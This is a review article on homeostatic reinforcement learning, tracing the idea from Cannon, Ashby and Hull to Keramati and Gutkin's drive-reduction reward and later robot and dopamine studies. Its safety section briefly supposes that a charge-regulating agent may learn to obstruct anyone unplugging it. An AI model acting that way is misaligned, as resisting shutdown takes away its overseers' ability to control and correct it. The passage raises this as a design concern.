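# Homeostatic reinforcement learning and artificial agents that regulate internal variables

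## Homeostasis, drives and reward: the ideas behind these agents

Homeostatic reinforcement learning trains artificial agents with a reward that depends on their own internal condition. Programmers usually reward a learning agent for results in the outside world, such as points in a game or parcels delivered. A homeostatic agent instead receives reward for keeping internal quantities, such as stored energy or temperature, near target values, as living bodies do. The method combines the idea of homeostasis from physiology, the idea of a drive from 1940s psychology, and a learning procedure from computer science. Researchers have used it to model how animals eat and drink and to train simulated bodies and robots, and some now propose homeostatic goals as a safety measure for AI.

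### Homeostasis and set points

Homeostasis means keeping internal conditions within the range a system needs to keep working. The American physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word in 1926 and defined it at length in 1929. He built on the work of the French physiologist Claude Bernard, who had argued that birds and mammals can live independently of the weather because they keep the fluids around their tissues nearly constant. In *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon*, Bechtel and Bich (2024) stress how much variation Cannon allowed. Cannon chose a Greek prefix meaning "similar" over one meaning "same", and he gave ranges for normal conditions. Human body temperature normally varies between 36.3 and 37.3°C over a day. At 42 to 43°C, proteins in the nerve cells coagulate, while a body at 24°C may survive but cannot be active. Blood glucose ordinarily varies between 70 and 130 milligrams per decilitre.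 When it rises above that range, the body stores some of the surplus as glycogen in the liver and muscles. When it falls below, the body breaks glycogen down again, and serious symptoms appear only at around 45 milligrams per decilitre.

A small delivery robot might have a battery that drains and a motor that heats up under load. Its charge and motor temperature are internal variables, meaning quantities in its own machinery that it has to regulate. If the robot stops at zero charge and its motor burns out above 90°C, those limits, which depend on the hardware, bound its viability range. The designer might then choose 70% charge and 40°C as set points, the values at which the robot should keep each variable, though these could be poor choices.

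Set points entered physiology after Cannon. Bechtel and Bich trace them to the cyberneticists, who in the 1940s began to describe animals and machines in the same terms of control. Their model was negative feedback: a device measures how far a variable is from its set point and acts to shrink the gap, as a thermostat does. In 1965 the physiologist Hammel wrote this down for body temperature as

R − R₀ = α(T_h − T_set)

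Here R is the body's metabolic level and R₀ is its resting level, so the left side is the corrective response. T_h is the measured temperature, T_set is the set point, and α determines how strongly the body responds to a given error. Some physiologists now doubt that bodies have a set point, because the brain region Hammel had in mind does not seem to compare anything with one. This doubt does not apply to robots, because their set point is a number in a program.

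Two thermostats would still not run the robot well, because their rules can conflict. One rule might send the robot to the charger whenever the charge is low, and the other might stop it whenever the motor is hot. When both conditions hold, what the robot should do depends on how far away the charger is and how fast the motor cools, but neither rule includes those factors.

### Ashby's homeostat

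By 1948 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby had built a machine that could restore its own stability. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) used the term essential variables for quantities that are closely tied to an animal's survival and to one another, so that a large change in one sooner or later leads to large changes in the rest. If a rat's pulse drops to zero, for example, its breathing soon stops and its temperature falls to that of the room. By Ashby's definition, an animal survives as long as its essential variables stay within their limits, and behaviour is adaptive if it keeps them there. Shivering is adaptive in this sense, and so is the behaviour of a cat that has learned to sit at the right distance from a fire instead of walking into it, as a kitten may.

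Ashby's machine, the homeostat, has four units. Each has a pivoting magnet on top and sends out a current proportional to the magnet's distance from the centre. This current goes to the other three units and pushes on their magnets, so when one magnet moves, it moves the others, and their movements affect it in turn. Two settings on each connection control the direction and strength of the push. With some settings, the magnets rest at the centre and return there after a nudge, while with others they drive one another further and further out.

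Ashby then added a 25-position stepping switch to each unit and took the values at those positions from a table of random numbers. When a magnet swings out to about 45°, a relay closes and the switch moves to its next position. The switch keeps moving until the magnet comes back. The four switches together give 390,625 combinations.

In one test Ashby connected two units, and the operator reversed one of the connections by hand. The magnets swung away from their central positions, and a switch stepped to a new setting, which happened to restore stability. After another reversal, the switch took three steps to find a stable setting. In another test Ashby tied two magnets together with a glass fibre, which nobody had thought of when the machine was built. The homeostat settled on values that were stable with the fibre in place, and became unstable again when the operator removed it.

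Ashby called this property ultrastability, and explained it by comparing the homeostat with an autopilot. If a mechanic connects an autopilot to the ailerons in reverse, it will keep making every roll worse. A homeostat connected the same way would also worsen the roll at first, but once the roll became large, it would change its own connections until the plane flew level.

The method's weakness is that it searches blindly. The switch moves to the next setting regardless of what the last one did, the machine stores only its current setting, and the search begins only after a variable has gone badly wrong. A delivery robot that tried new behaviour only when its battery was nearly flat would have time for few attempts before it ran out of power.

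### Hull's drives, and what counted against them

Meanwhile, the psychologist Clark Hull of Yale had tied learning to bodily need in *Principles of Behavior* (1943). Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) explain in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* that a need is a departure of the internal state from its best value, and the drive turns that need into motivation. In later models based on Hull's theory, the drive is a number that measures how far the internal variables are from their set points, and it is zero when all of them are at their set points. Hull's central postulate concerned reward. In a University of Idaho lecture's paraphrase, it holds that when a response to a stimulus is followed by a decrease in need, the stimulus becomes more likely to produce that response. For example, if a hungry rat presses a lever and gets food that reduces its hunger, it presses the lever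 more readily next time.

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe Hull's drive-reduction theory as the dominant theory of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s, and list evidence against it. Before they have any deficit to reduce, animals eat and drink, shiver at a cue that predicts cold, and release insulin ahead of a meal. Some of these responses push a variable away from its set point, so under Hull's theory they should be punishing. Laurençon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, conclude that explaining such behaviour requires modelling the animal's surroundings and what it has learned to expect from them, as well as its internal state.

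Another difficulty is that people work for money and animals work for a light that comes on before food, although neither provides food itself. Psychologists call these secondary rewards, and a theory that defines reward as the reduction of a need does not obviously explain them.

The most direct test was to reduce the need while bypassing the mouth. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, thirsty animals had learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenters then disconnected the green key and offered a yellow one. Animals took to the yellow key quickly if it delivered water to the mouth, but not if it delivered the same amount through a tube into the stomach. Yet the route made no difference to when the animals stopped, which depended only on the total amount of water. So water in the stomach could quench thirst without rewarding the pecking that delivered it.

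Experiments with food suggest the same thing, though less clearly. Sclafani (2016), in *Garvin L. Holman and Post-Oral Flavor Preference Conditioning*, recounts how Holman tried in 1968 to repeat an earlier finding that rats would press a bar for food pumped into the stomach. The earlier experimenters had used chilled food and a tube through the nose, so the rats could feel the cold in their throats. With warm food, or a tube that avoided the throat, most rats lost interest. A few kept pressing, but they licked and gnawed the bar as if eating it, and they stopped pressing when Holman used a bar that retracted.

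Food in the stomach can be rewarding. Holman's own rats came to prefer a flavour that had preceded a stomach feed, and Sclafani's laboratory later found a 96% preference for such a flavour in rats with unlimited food. That result is also a problem for Hull's theory, because those rats had no hunger to reduce. Mice learned to prefer a flavour paired with a form of glucose they could not use for energy, but not one paired with fructose, which does supply energy. The gut seems to respond more to a chemical sign of nourishment than to the correction of a deficit.

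Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, gives most weight to experiments from the 1960s with electrodes in the hypothalamus. Rats worked to switch the current on, so it was rewarding, but it also made them start eating, drinking or mating, so it seemed to raise their drives. This should not happen if reward is a fall in drive. Berridge is a leading proponent of the rival view that hunger works mainly by making food more attractive, but he concedes that the drive-reduction idea still has defenders. In one recent study, mice worked to turn off the neurons that made them thirsty, as Hull would have expected. The results for hunger neurons conflict. Mice avoided a flavour that had accompanied stimulation of these neurons, but in other experiments they worked to turn the stimulation on.

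### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn from reward. At each step the agent is in some state, which for the delivery robot would include its position, charge and motor temperature. The agent chooses an action, such as moving forward, resting or docking with the charger. The action leads to a new state and yields a reward, which is a number. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, and the agent's task is to find the policy that collects the most reward over time.

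Rewards that come later count for less. The agent multiplies each one by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, and adds up the results:

V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose only docking brings a reward, and that reward is 1. With γ = 0.9, a position one move from the charger is worth 1, one two moves away is worth 0.9, and one three moves away is worth 0.81. With γ = 0.5, the values are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so a distant charger adds little to a position's value.

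The robot has to learn these values. At first it moves more or less at random. When it docks, the reward exceeds its estimate, so it raises the estimate for the position beside the charger. On a later trip, reaching that position counts as an improvement, so the estimate for the position before it rises too. Over many trips, the values spread backwards from the charger. A light that regularly precedes food can acquire value in the same way, without reducing any need. This is how Keramati and Gutkin's later model, which uses the fall in drive as its reward, deals with the problem that money posed for Hull.

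The standard theory doesn't specify where the reward comes from. Yoshida and colleagues note that the designer decides it in advance. This causes few problems in a board game, where everyone agrees on what winning is, but choosing a reward is harder for the delivery robot. If the robot gets a reward of 1 for each parcel, it will learn to recharge only to the extent that a flat battery reduces its deliveries. The designer can add penalties for low charge and a hot motor, but then has to set the size of each by hand. Computing the reward from the drive addresses this by making the value of an outcome depend on the agent's condition. Charging then earns a large reward when the battery is at 10% and none at 70%. The designer still has to choose the variables and their set points.

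### Allostasis

Sterling and Eyer introduced the term allostasis in 1988 for regulation by prediction, in which the body adjusts its internal variables before a demand arises. They meant it to replace homeostasis, which they took to mean correcting an error after it appears. Prediction has an advantage when the response is slow. The biologist Moore-Ede, who preferred the term "predictive homeostasis", pointed out that some responses require the body to make new proteins, and that it must start making them before they are needed.

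The delivery robot faces the same problem at the foot of a long hill. If it waits for the motor to overheat, it will have to stop halfway, so it should first cool the motor below 40°C and perhaps charge above 70%. A designer could produce this behaviour by shifting the set points before a climb. But a reinforcement learner with fixed set points can also learn it, because it chooses actions by their discounted effect over the whole trip and will accept a small error now to avoid a large one later. Yoshida and colleagues make this point about homeostatic agents in general. Keramati and Gutkin still see a difference, because allostatic theory treats anticipation as a reflex triggered by a cue, whereas a learner can acquire an arbitrary action, such as pressing a lever for warmth. Bechtel and Bich consider the dispute over terms unnecessary, since Cannon's idea of homeostasis was always broad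 enough to include prediction.

### Stakes and safety

Does regulating internal variables give an artificial system stakes, meaning something that the system itself, rather than its designers or users, can lose or gain? The cyberneticists came close to saying yes. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow argued in 1943 that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, and they took a system with such feedback to have a purpose of its own. That seems to include a thermostat, which many people will find too generous. Ashby's homeostat still works when its magnets are far off centre, as it must for its switches to step. By contrast, a robot with a burnt-out motor is not in working order, and a dead animal is gone. Man and Damasio have gone further than the cyberneticists and proposed robots with feelings that arise from their internal states.

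Such regulation could make a system safer or more dangerous. An agent whose reward depends on its own charge may learn to obstruct anyone who tries to unplug it. But once the robot reaches 70% charge, it gains nothing from more, whereas an agent that earns a point per parcel always gains from one more delivery, whatever it has to do to make it.

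## Keramati and Gutkin's model: reward as a reduction in need

A robot that gains nothing by charging past 70% needs a reward that depends on how full its battery already is. Keramati and Gutkin proposed a general formula for such a reward in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011) and developed it further in their 2014 paper. They wanted to explain how an animal's bodily needs determine what it finds rewarding.

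Others had already connected reinforcement learning with internal states. In 1994 Hugues Bersini trained an agent that was punished whenever an internal variable left a fixed zone, and in 2006 Konidaris and Barto used a difference in drive as the reward. Keramati and Gutkin added an explicit function from bodily state to drive and a proof about what an agent does when it maximises the resulting reward.

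### The drive function

The model treats the body's condition as a point in a space with one axis for each internal variable. The internal state H = (h₁, h₂, …, h_N) lists the current values, and the set point H* = (h₁*, h₂*, …, h_N*) lists the target values. The drive measures how far apart they are:

D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + … + |h_N* − h_N|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The modeller chooses the exponents n and m. With m = n = 2, the drive is the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance, so an animal that is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water has a drive of 5. The 2014 text mistakenly gives m = n = 1 as the Euclidean case, but those values add up the deviations, which makes the drive 7. With n = 4 and m = 2, the same animal has a drive of about 18.4, because raising the deviations to a higher power makes large ones count for much more.

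Suppose an action brings an outcome K, such as a mouthful of food, which changes the internal state from H to H + K. The reward is the fall in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

The drive-reduction reward is positive when an outcome moves the body towards the set point and negative when it moves the body away, so food is a punishment for an animal that has already eaten enough. A learning algorithm can use this reward like any other.

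The drawback is that the agent has to learn about its internal condition as well as its surroundings, because the reward from the same berry changes with the agent's needs. An agent with 100 possible locations, 10 levels of hunger and 10 levels of thirst faces 10,000 combinations, and each further need multiplies that number. Keramati and Gutkin conceded that learning soon becomes impractical unless the agent can generalise from one combination to another.

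Animals seem to have such methods. *Reward Bases*, a later paper on the same problem, cites evidence that animals change their preferences at once when their needs change, without having to try the reward in the new state. If an animal knows which outcome each action brings, it can in principle work out the new reward from the formula. Habits are harder to update because, on the usual theory, the brain stores a value for the action but not its outcome. Keramati and Gutkin argued that the best available correction is to multiply every stored value by the ratio of the new drive to the old one. This is accurate only if all the deficits change in the same proportion. If an animal became hungrier but not thirstier, the correction would also make it pursue its water-seeking habits more vigorously, as some psychologists have proposed that animals do.

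### Why maximising the reward minimises the drive

The central result concerns an agent that starts with drive D₀ and eventually reaches the set point, where the drive is zero. Its first reward is D₀ − D₁, its second is D₁ − D₂, and so on. With a discount factor γ, the total is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after D₀ occurs twice in this sum. The agent loses D₁ in the first bracket and gets it back in the second, but by then it is worth only γD₁, so the net loss is (1 − γ)D₁. In the same way D₂ costs γ(1 − γ)D₂. Collecting the terms gives

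total discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The last bracket is the discounted sum of the drives along the path. The agent cannot change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive when γ is below 1, so the path with the most reward is also the path with the smallest discounted sum of drives.

For example, let D₀ = 10 and γ = 0.9. If the agent goes to a drive of 5 and then to 0, its discounted total reward is 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5. If it goes to 12 first, then to 5 and then to 0, its rewards are −2, 7 and 5, and their discounted total is −2 + 6.3 + 4.05 = 8.35, which is 1.15 less than without the detour.

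Without discounting, both paths give 10. The agent regains all the reward it loses by moving away from the set point, so it has no reason to prefer eating now to starving for a week and eating afterwards. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that discounting has a biological function because it makes the animal correct a deviation as soon as it can and put off anything that causes one. They predict that an animal offered one outcome that reduces its drive and another that raises it by the same amount will take the helpful one first.

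A designer could also get this behaviour from a deviation penalty, which is a reward equal to minus the current drive at every step. The equation shows that, for paths to the set point, the two rewards rank policies in the same order when γ is below 1. The rankings differ when γ is 1. In the example, the drives add up to 5 on the direct path and 17 on the detour, so a deviation penalty still ranks the direct path higher. Discounting is therefore necessary only because the model defines reward as a change in drive.

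Yoshida and colleagues connect the result to reward shaping, in which a programmer adds rewards that speed up learning without changing which policy is best. The drive-reduction reward for a step from drive D to drive D′ is the sum of two terms. The first, D − γD′, has the form of a shaping reward, so it does not change the best policy. The second, −(1 − γ)D′, is a scaled-down deviation penalty.

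The proof is narrower than the 2014 abstract might suggest. It works for any drive function that is zero at the set point, so it doesn't support the model's particular drive formula. It also assumes that the agent reaches the set point. The equation still holds for an infinite run with a bounded drive, but a run that ends away from the set point, as when the agent dies, leaves an extra term.

### Dose, deprivation, competing needs and risk

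The exponents affect how the agent behaves. Keramati and Gutkin wanted the reward to have four properties known from experiments with animals, and found that it has them when n > m > 1. The case n = 4 and m = 2 is easy to work through because, with a single need, the drive is the square of the deficit.

The reward grows with the amount of food. At a food deficit of 3, the drive is 9. One unit of food lowers the drive to 4, for a reward of 5. Two units give a reward of 8, and three give 9. Consistent with this, rats keep pressing a lever longer for larger portions when each successive portion requires more presses than the last.

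The reward for a given dose also grows with deprivation. One unit of food is worth 5 at a deficit of 3 but only 1 at a deficit of 1. The general rule comes from the rate at which a very small amount of food reduces the drive. If x is the food deficit and S is the sum inside the brackets of the drive function, this rate is

(n/m) × x^(n−1) × S^(1/m − 1)

When food is the only need, S equals xⁿ and the rate becomes (n/m) × x^(n/m − 1), which rises with x only if n is greater than m. If n equals m, a unit of food is worth the same to a starving animal as to one that has nearly finished its meal.

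Competing needs reduce the reward. Suppose the animal with a food deficit of 3 also has a water deficit of 3. Its drive is √(81 + 81), or about 12.7, and one unit of food lowers it to √(16 + 81), or about 9.8. The reward for the food is about 2.9 instead of 5. In the general rule, the exponent of S is negative whenever m is greater than 1, so anything that raises S reduces the reward for the food. Keramati and Gutkin cite findings that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and that animals short of calcium have less appetite for phosphorus.

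Finally, the agent avoids risk. At a deficit of 3, a guaranteed unit of food gives a reward of 5, while an even chance of two units or none gives (8 + 0)/2 = 4 on average. Each extra unit adds less reward than the one before because the drive curve flattens near the set point. In a simulation, an agent could stay in either of two compartments that supplied the same amount of energy on average, one steadily and the other unpredictably. It learned to prefer the steady one because rare large deviations reduce reward more than frequent small ones.

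These conditions are printed differently across the papers. The 2011 paper has m > n > 2, the 2014 paper reverses the sign of the inequality for competing needs, and the 2025 review by Yoshida and colleagues swaps m and n. The condition n > m > 1 is correct for the drive function given above.

Keramati and Gutkin chose the exponents to give these four properties, so the match with the experiments is only a weak test of their model. They do derive one prediction that distinguishes it from earlier models, which is that reward rises with the dose and then falls. At a deficit of 3, three units of food give a total reward of 9, a fourth overshoots the set point and reduces the total to 8, and a portion of seven units gives −7. Several earlier models instead multiply the size of the outcome by the level of deprivation, so reward rises linearly with the dose. This linear reward approximates Keramati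 and Gutkin's for small outcomes, but it cannot produce risk aversion or competition between needs.

### Acting before there is a deficit

Hull's theory had trouble explaining why animals shiver before they are cold. In their 2011 paper, Keramati and Gutkin considered an animal that is warned its temperature is about to drop by l. If it first warms itself by k, it spends one step k above the set point and the next step l − k below it. If the drop is 2 degrees and the drive is the squared distance from the set point, doing nothing gives drives of 0 and 4, for a total of 4, while first warming up by 1 degree gives 1 and 1, for a total of 2. When γ is close to 1, the best response is to warm up by about l/2. If the drive were the distance itself rather than its square, both choices would total 2 and the animal would gain nothing by shivering early.

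The 2014 paper applies this to an experiment on alcohol. Ethanol lowers a rat's body temperature. The experimenters injected rats with ethanol every day, always after a distinctive cue, and measured their temperature over the next two hours. On the first day it fell markedly, but over eight days the fall gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the rats got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. They had evidently learned to warm up when the cue appeared.

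In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, the agent sees the cue and either starts a warming response or does nothing. Either way, the ethanol follows an hour later. The reward for each choice is the discounted sum of the changes in drive over the next 24 hours. Warming up leads to smaller deviations, so the simulated agents chose it more and more often, and their temperature overshot when the ethanol did not arrive. Keramati and Gutkin fitted the model's parameters to the eight training days and then used the same values for the days without ethanol and the later retraining, so the results for those later periods were predictions, though modest ones.

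Another simulation shows how an agent that learns only from experience can avoid dangerous states, such as overheating, without first reaching them. Keramati and Gutkin gave an agent a single internal variable, started the variable 30 units from its set point and let the agent move it one unit up or down at each step. At first the agent moves at random, so a long run in one direction is unlikely. The chance of ten successive steps away from the set point is about 1 in 1,000. The agent soon returns to a state from which it has already moved away from the set point, and because that move was punished, the agent is less likely to repeat it. In a million steps, the agent never went more than 40 units from the set point. Among 100,000 agents that took 1,500 steps each, the largest deviation was 61 units.

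Such an agent's safety depends on how wide its viability range is. Nothing in the simulation kills the agent, but the one that reached 61 would have died if the limit had been 50. The agents could also take only small steps and undo any of them, whereas a real animal can eat a poisonous berry in a single bite. Keramati and Gutkin got the same pattern when they set the discount factor to 1, so the avoidance seems to come from how these agents learn from one step at a time, not from the equivalence proof.

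### Taste, water and overeating

Food takes a long time to digest, yet a sweet taste is rewarding immediately. Keramati and Gutkin therefore assume that the brain does not wait for the drive to fall. It estimates the effect of an outcome from taste and other sensations in the mouth, and computes the reward from this estimate, written K̂:

r = D(H) − D(H + K̂)

The internal state changes by the true amount K. Keramati and Gutkin use this distinction to explain an experiment in which thirsty animals pecked a key for water in the mouth but not for water delivered through a tube into the stomach. In their simulation, water from the tube has a K̂ of zero, so it brings no reward and the agent never learns to peck the yellow key. Agents that get the water by mouth peck faster as they learn what the key does, then slow down as their thirst disappears.

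When half of the water arrives by mouth and half through the tube, the simulated agent takes in the same total as before, because only the amount it actually receives moves it towards the set point. But it senses half as much water at each peck, so each peck is less rewarding and it drinks more slowly. Keramati and Gutkin predict that real animals will also reach satiety sooner when more of the water passes through the mouth.

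The result for the tube follows almost directly from setting K̂ to zero, but newer experiments suggest that this assumption is too simple. In *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states* (Grove, Gray and colleagues, 2022), thirsty mice drank for five minutes while the experimenters recorded neurons that release dopamine, a chemical closely involved in learning from reward. Some of the neurons responded during drinking. About ten minutes after drinking began, when the bottle was gone, 39% of the neurons became active as the water reached the blood. Water pumped straight into the stomach had a similar delayed effect. The mice also learned to prefer one fluid to another solely because it rehydrated them better, but they did not learn this when the experimenters silenced the dopamine neurons after the mice had drunk.

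So a change in the body can drive learning without taste, as Sclafani's work on flavours had already suggested for food. This can still be consistent with the idea of an estimate, because Keramati and Gutkin allow that animals may learn the estimate from experience, and a delayed signal from the blood could correct it. Yoshida and colleagues regard the finding as possible support for the model for this reason.

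The estimate K̂ can be wrong. Saccharin tastes sweet but supplies no energy, so an animal that works for it is computing its reward from a K̂ that is far too high. The equivalence proof does not apply to this animal, because the reward it maximises does not match the changes in its actual drive.

Keramati and Gutkin model overeating with a simpler distortion. They add a bonus T to the reward for very tasty food, whatever the state of the body:

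r = D(H) − D(H + K) + T

Suppose that the drive is the squared distance from the set point, and that x is the amount by which the internal state already exceeds it. The reward for eating an amount K is then

x² − (x + K)² + T = −2K(x − T/(2K)) − K²

An agent without the bonus would get exactly the same reward if its set point were higher by T/(2K). With K = 1 and T = 4, the shift is 2 units. At the original set point, another mouthful raises the drive by 1 but brings a bonus of 4, so the agent eats. One unit above the set point, a mouthful raises the drive by 3, which is still less than the bonus, so the agent eats again. Two units above, a mouthful would raise the drive by 5, which is more than the bonus, so the agent stops.

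In the simulation, agents that started with a deficit of 50 returned to the set point on ordinary food but settled above it on tasty food with the same energy content. When they could choose, they preferred the tasty food and again settled above the set point. The formula also implies that the overshoot is smaller when each portion contains more energy, since K is in the denominator. One can equally read the bonus as a faulty sense of hunger, because the agent behaves as if its internal state were T/(2K) lower than it is.

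The bonus T causes overeating because it does not cancel out. An agent that moves away from the set point and back gets no net gain from the changes in drive, apart from discounting, but it collects T with every mouthful. Keramati and Gutkin introduced T specifically to produce overeating, citing evidence that fatty and sugary foods stimulate the brain's reward system even after an animal has met its energy needs. The simulation therefore shows how a homeostatic agent can go wrong, but it is weaker evidence about whether people overeat for this reason.

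### Drive as surprise

Keramati and Gutkin also propose that their drive is the same as "surprise" in free-energy theory, an account of the brain associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. In this theory, organisms act to keep surprise low. Surprise is a technical term for −ln p(H), where p(H) is the probability of finding the organism in state H. A fish out of water is in a surprising state in this sense because fish are rarely found out of water.

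To connect the two, they suppose that evolution has led each species to occupy internal states with a probability proportional to e^(−D(H)). The surprise of a state then equals its drive plus a constant. If the drive is the squared distance from the set point, the probabilities form a bell curve, and an animal is about 8,100 times less likely to be at a deviation of 3 than at the set point.

Keramati and Gutkin still consider their theory different from free-energy theory. Free-energy theory describes what an organism optimises, while theirs describes a procedure that could do the optimising. The mathematics also differs, since free-energy theory relies on approximate statistical inference. The simplifications in that inference limit an organism's rationality, whereas in Keramati and Gutkin's model the learning algorithm limits it. Their agent also needs reward, which free-energy theory does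 not require.

One can define a suitable p for almost any reasonable drive function, so the identity is not very informative on its own. To test whether it describes animals, researchers could measure how often a species occupies each internal state, separately measure how hard its members work to leave those states, and check whether the two agree.

### Evidence from dopamine neurons

If reward is a fall in drive, a drop of salt water should reward an animal that is short of salt and punish one that is not. Researchers can test this by measuring the activity of dopamine neurons. According to a widely held theory, bursts of activity in these neurons signal a prediction error, which is the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. Reinforcement learners use the same quantity to correct their estimates.

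In *Flexible value coding in the mesolimbic dopamine system*, Ozawa, Nakagawa and colleagues (2025) kept mice short of water, then of salt, then of water again. In each period the mice could lick a spout for single drops of water or salt water. Thirsty mice licked eagerly for water and soon stopped when they got strong salt water. Their dopamine neurons became more active after water, but after salt water the neurons' activity rose briefly and then fell below its starting level. When the mice lacked salt, both the licking and the neurons' responses reversed.

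Ozawa and colleagues then simulated the experiment with a homeostatic agent that regulates water and sodium together. For a thirsty agent, water gave a large positive prediction error. Weak salt water gave a smaller one, because the salt offset some of the benefit, and strong salt water gave a negative one. For an agent short of salt, plain water was a punishment because it diluted the remaining sodium. The model matched the direction of the responses but not their exact size. Ozawa and colleagues also caution that dopamine may partly reflect how vigorously the mice lick. Neuroscientists disagree about whether dopamine affects how good food tastes or only how much an animal wants it.

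Need also affects the response to cues, before the animal has eaten or drunk anything. Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025), in *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, taught mice that one tone meant food and another meant water. Many of the same dopamine neurons responded to both tones, but the response to the food tone was larger in hungry mice, and the response to the water tone was larger in thirsty mice. The experimenters then stimulated hunger-promoting neurons in mice that had eaten as much as they wanted. Their dopamine response to the food tone became larger than that of mice that had gone without food overnight, while their response to the water tone did not change. These mice had no energy deficit, so the reward system was evidently responding to a signal of need that did not match the body's condition. The study does not test whether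 needs compete, because the mice were never deprived of food and water at the same time during the tests.

A more recent result fits the model less well. In *Rapidly decreasing phasic dopamine responses precede a hedonic switch* (2026), Bazzino, Russchen and colleagues infused salt water into the mouths of rats that lacked sodium. The dopamine response faded only after the rats had received about as much sodium as such rats typically lose, as one would expect if the brain compares the body's state with a set point. But the response dropped sharply, just before the rats' behaviour changed, whereas under the drive function above the value of each infusion should decline gradually as the deficit shrinks.

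### The reviewers' objections and the model's limits

The journal *eLife* at first rejected the 2014 paper, then accepted a revised version after an appeal. It published the reviewers' letters together with Keramati and Gutkin's replies. The editors asked how a theory of bodily stability could be right when people become obese and take drugs, and Keramati and Gutkin answered with the overeating simulation. A reviewer complained that the paper claimed to rescue Hull and settle half a century of controversy, and they withdrew that claim. They also removed an explanation of why animals briefly respond more when rewards stop, conceding that it was too speculative.

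The same reviewer thought their account of anticipation merely reinvented Berridge's theory of incentive salience, in which a cue becomes attractive through learning. Keramati and Gutkin replied that the mathematical version of that theory multiplies a learned value by a factor for the animal's present need. The rat in the ethanol experiment still has a normal temperature when it sees the cue, so on their reading this factor would not motivate it to warm up. In their own model, the learned value already includes the deviations that the response will prevent.

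Another reviewer, who wrote as the originator of the free-energy principle, argued that the discount factor and the exponents n and m were ad hoc. A theory of optimal behaviour should not have numbers that the modeller can adjust to fit the data. The published paper suggests that evolution could have set the exponents and the set point, but it gives no independent way to find their values and uses different parameters for rats and pigeons. According to the paper, the main patterns hold over a wide range of values.

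The sharpest exchange was about discounting. A reviewer found it "bizarre" to explain why animals discount the future using a path on which body temperature rises to 45°C and then returns to normal. An animal at 45°C does not recover, so the theory seemed to solve a problem that it had created. A simpler explanation is that the future is uncertain. Keramati and Gutkin responded with the simulation of agents that avoid extreme states, and dropped the claim that theirs was the only explanation of discounting. In the second round of review, another reviewer still doubted that they had fully addressed the point.

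The objection seems right about extreme states, since neither the proof nor the simulation includes a state from which the animal cannot recover. It is weaker for ordinary deviations, because an animal can recover from missing a meal, and an undiscounted drive-reduction reward would leave it indifferent about when to eat. But the comparison with a deviation penalty shows that this indifference is a reason to discount only if the animal's reward is the change in drive.

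The reviewer also questioned whether any experiment could prove the theory wrong, and Keramati and Gutkin added five predictions. One concerns an animal that gets 1 gram of food for each lever press during the first hour and 0.125 grams during the second. A thermostat-like controller, which responds whenever the internal state falls below the set point, would switch immediately from a slow, steady rate of pressing to a faster one. Their agent still expects a full gram, so it waits for the usual interval, is then well below its set point, and presses several times in quick succession before settling into a steady rate.

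A reviewer of the revised paper pointed out that reward-seeking and stability are equivalent only because the model defines reward that way, so Keramati and Gutkin added "within this framework" to the abstract. They accept that the theory covers only rewards with a regulatory system behind them, which excludes novelty and, at least in 2014, social contact. They also accept that survival may matter in evolution mainly as a means to reproduction, as when parents sacrifice themselves for their young. Yoshida and colleagues report more recent proposals to extend the model by treating a person's financial goals as set points. They also report evidence that the brain may regulate social contact in a similar way to food and water.

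Some of the model's simplifications also matter for machines. The agent reads its internal variables without error, whereas interoception, the sensing of one's own internal state, is noisy in animals and may be unreliable in robots. The set point is fixed, although a shifting one might help explain drug tolerance, and researchers have since used a model with a shifting set point for cocaine addiction. Each of the 2014 simulations has only one internal variable and a choice between two or three actions, so none shows that an agent can learn to meet several needs at once while also learning to move a body towards its food.

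## Simulated bodies and robots trained on homeostatic reward

An animal has to find food and coordinate its legs to reach it, but a reward that depends only on hunger doesn't specify how to do either. Since Keramati and Gutkin's 2014 paper, researchers have tested whether agents can learn both from homeostatic reward using deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network computes the agent's actions from its sensor readings. Each additional need multiplies the number of states, but the network doesn't have to learn about each one separately because it responds similarly to similar states.

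Konidaris and Barto had already described a learning agent with several drives in 2006. Its reward added up the drives, each multiplied by a priority. According to Laurençon and colleagues, the priorities gave more weight to resources that were hard to reach, and each move made every need worse by a fixed amount unless the agent consumed the matching resource. Laurençon and colleagues left priorities out of their own model because an agent can learn which resources are scarce by exploring. Yoshida (2018) derived a reward from the probability of survival. Agents trained on it learned to eat food and avoid poison, in some cases from images, but they chose from a fixed list of actions.

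### A simulated animal that walks to its food

The next step was to let the network control the joints of a simulated body directly. In *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021) did this and compared several homeostatic rewards from earlier studies. The drive-reduction reward worked best. A plain reward for capturing food did not produce homeostatic behaviour.

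The drive-reduction reward may have succeeded partly because simulated animals can die. Suppose a run ends when the drive exceeds 1, and an agent with a drive of 0.8 can see no food. Under a deviation penalty, surviving another 100 steps at that drive gives a total penalty of 80 before discounting, while dying at once gives a penalty of about 1, so the agent does better by dying. Under the drive-reduction reward, surviving at that drive gives a reward of zero, while dying gives −0.2 and removes the chance to earn 0.8 by recovering. The two rewards rank policies in the same order only if the agent cannot escape its deficit by ending the run.

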